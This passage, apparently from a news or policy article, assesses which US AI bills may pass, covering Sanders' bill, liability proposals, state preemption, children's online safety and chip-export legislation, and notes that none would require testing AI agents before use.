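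Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January, but it has almost no chance of becoming law while Trump is president. Liability may have better prospects because Hawley and some other Republicans want it too. Congress is also less likely to override state laws, since most Democrats want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. The laws in New York, Illinois and California should therefore continue to apply. According to the law firm's analysis, the bills most likely to pass are those on children's online safety and chip exports. The former would address a present harm, and the latter would help preserve the lead that makes a slowdown feasible. But neither kind of bill would require anyone to test an AI agent before a company uses it.
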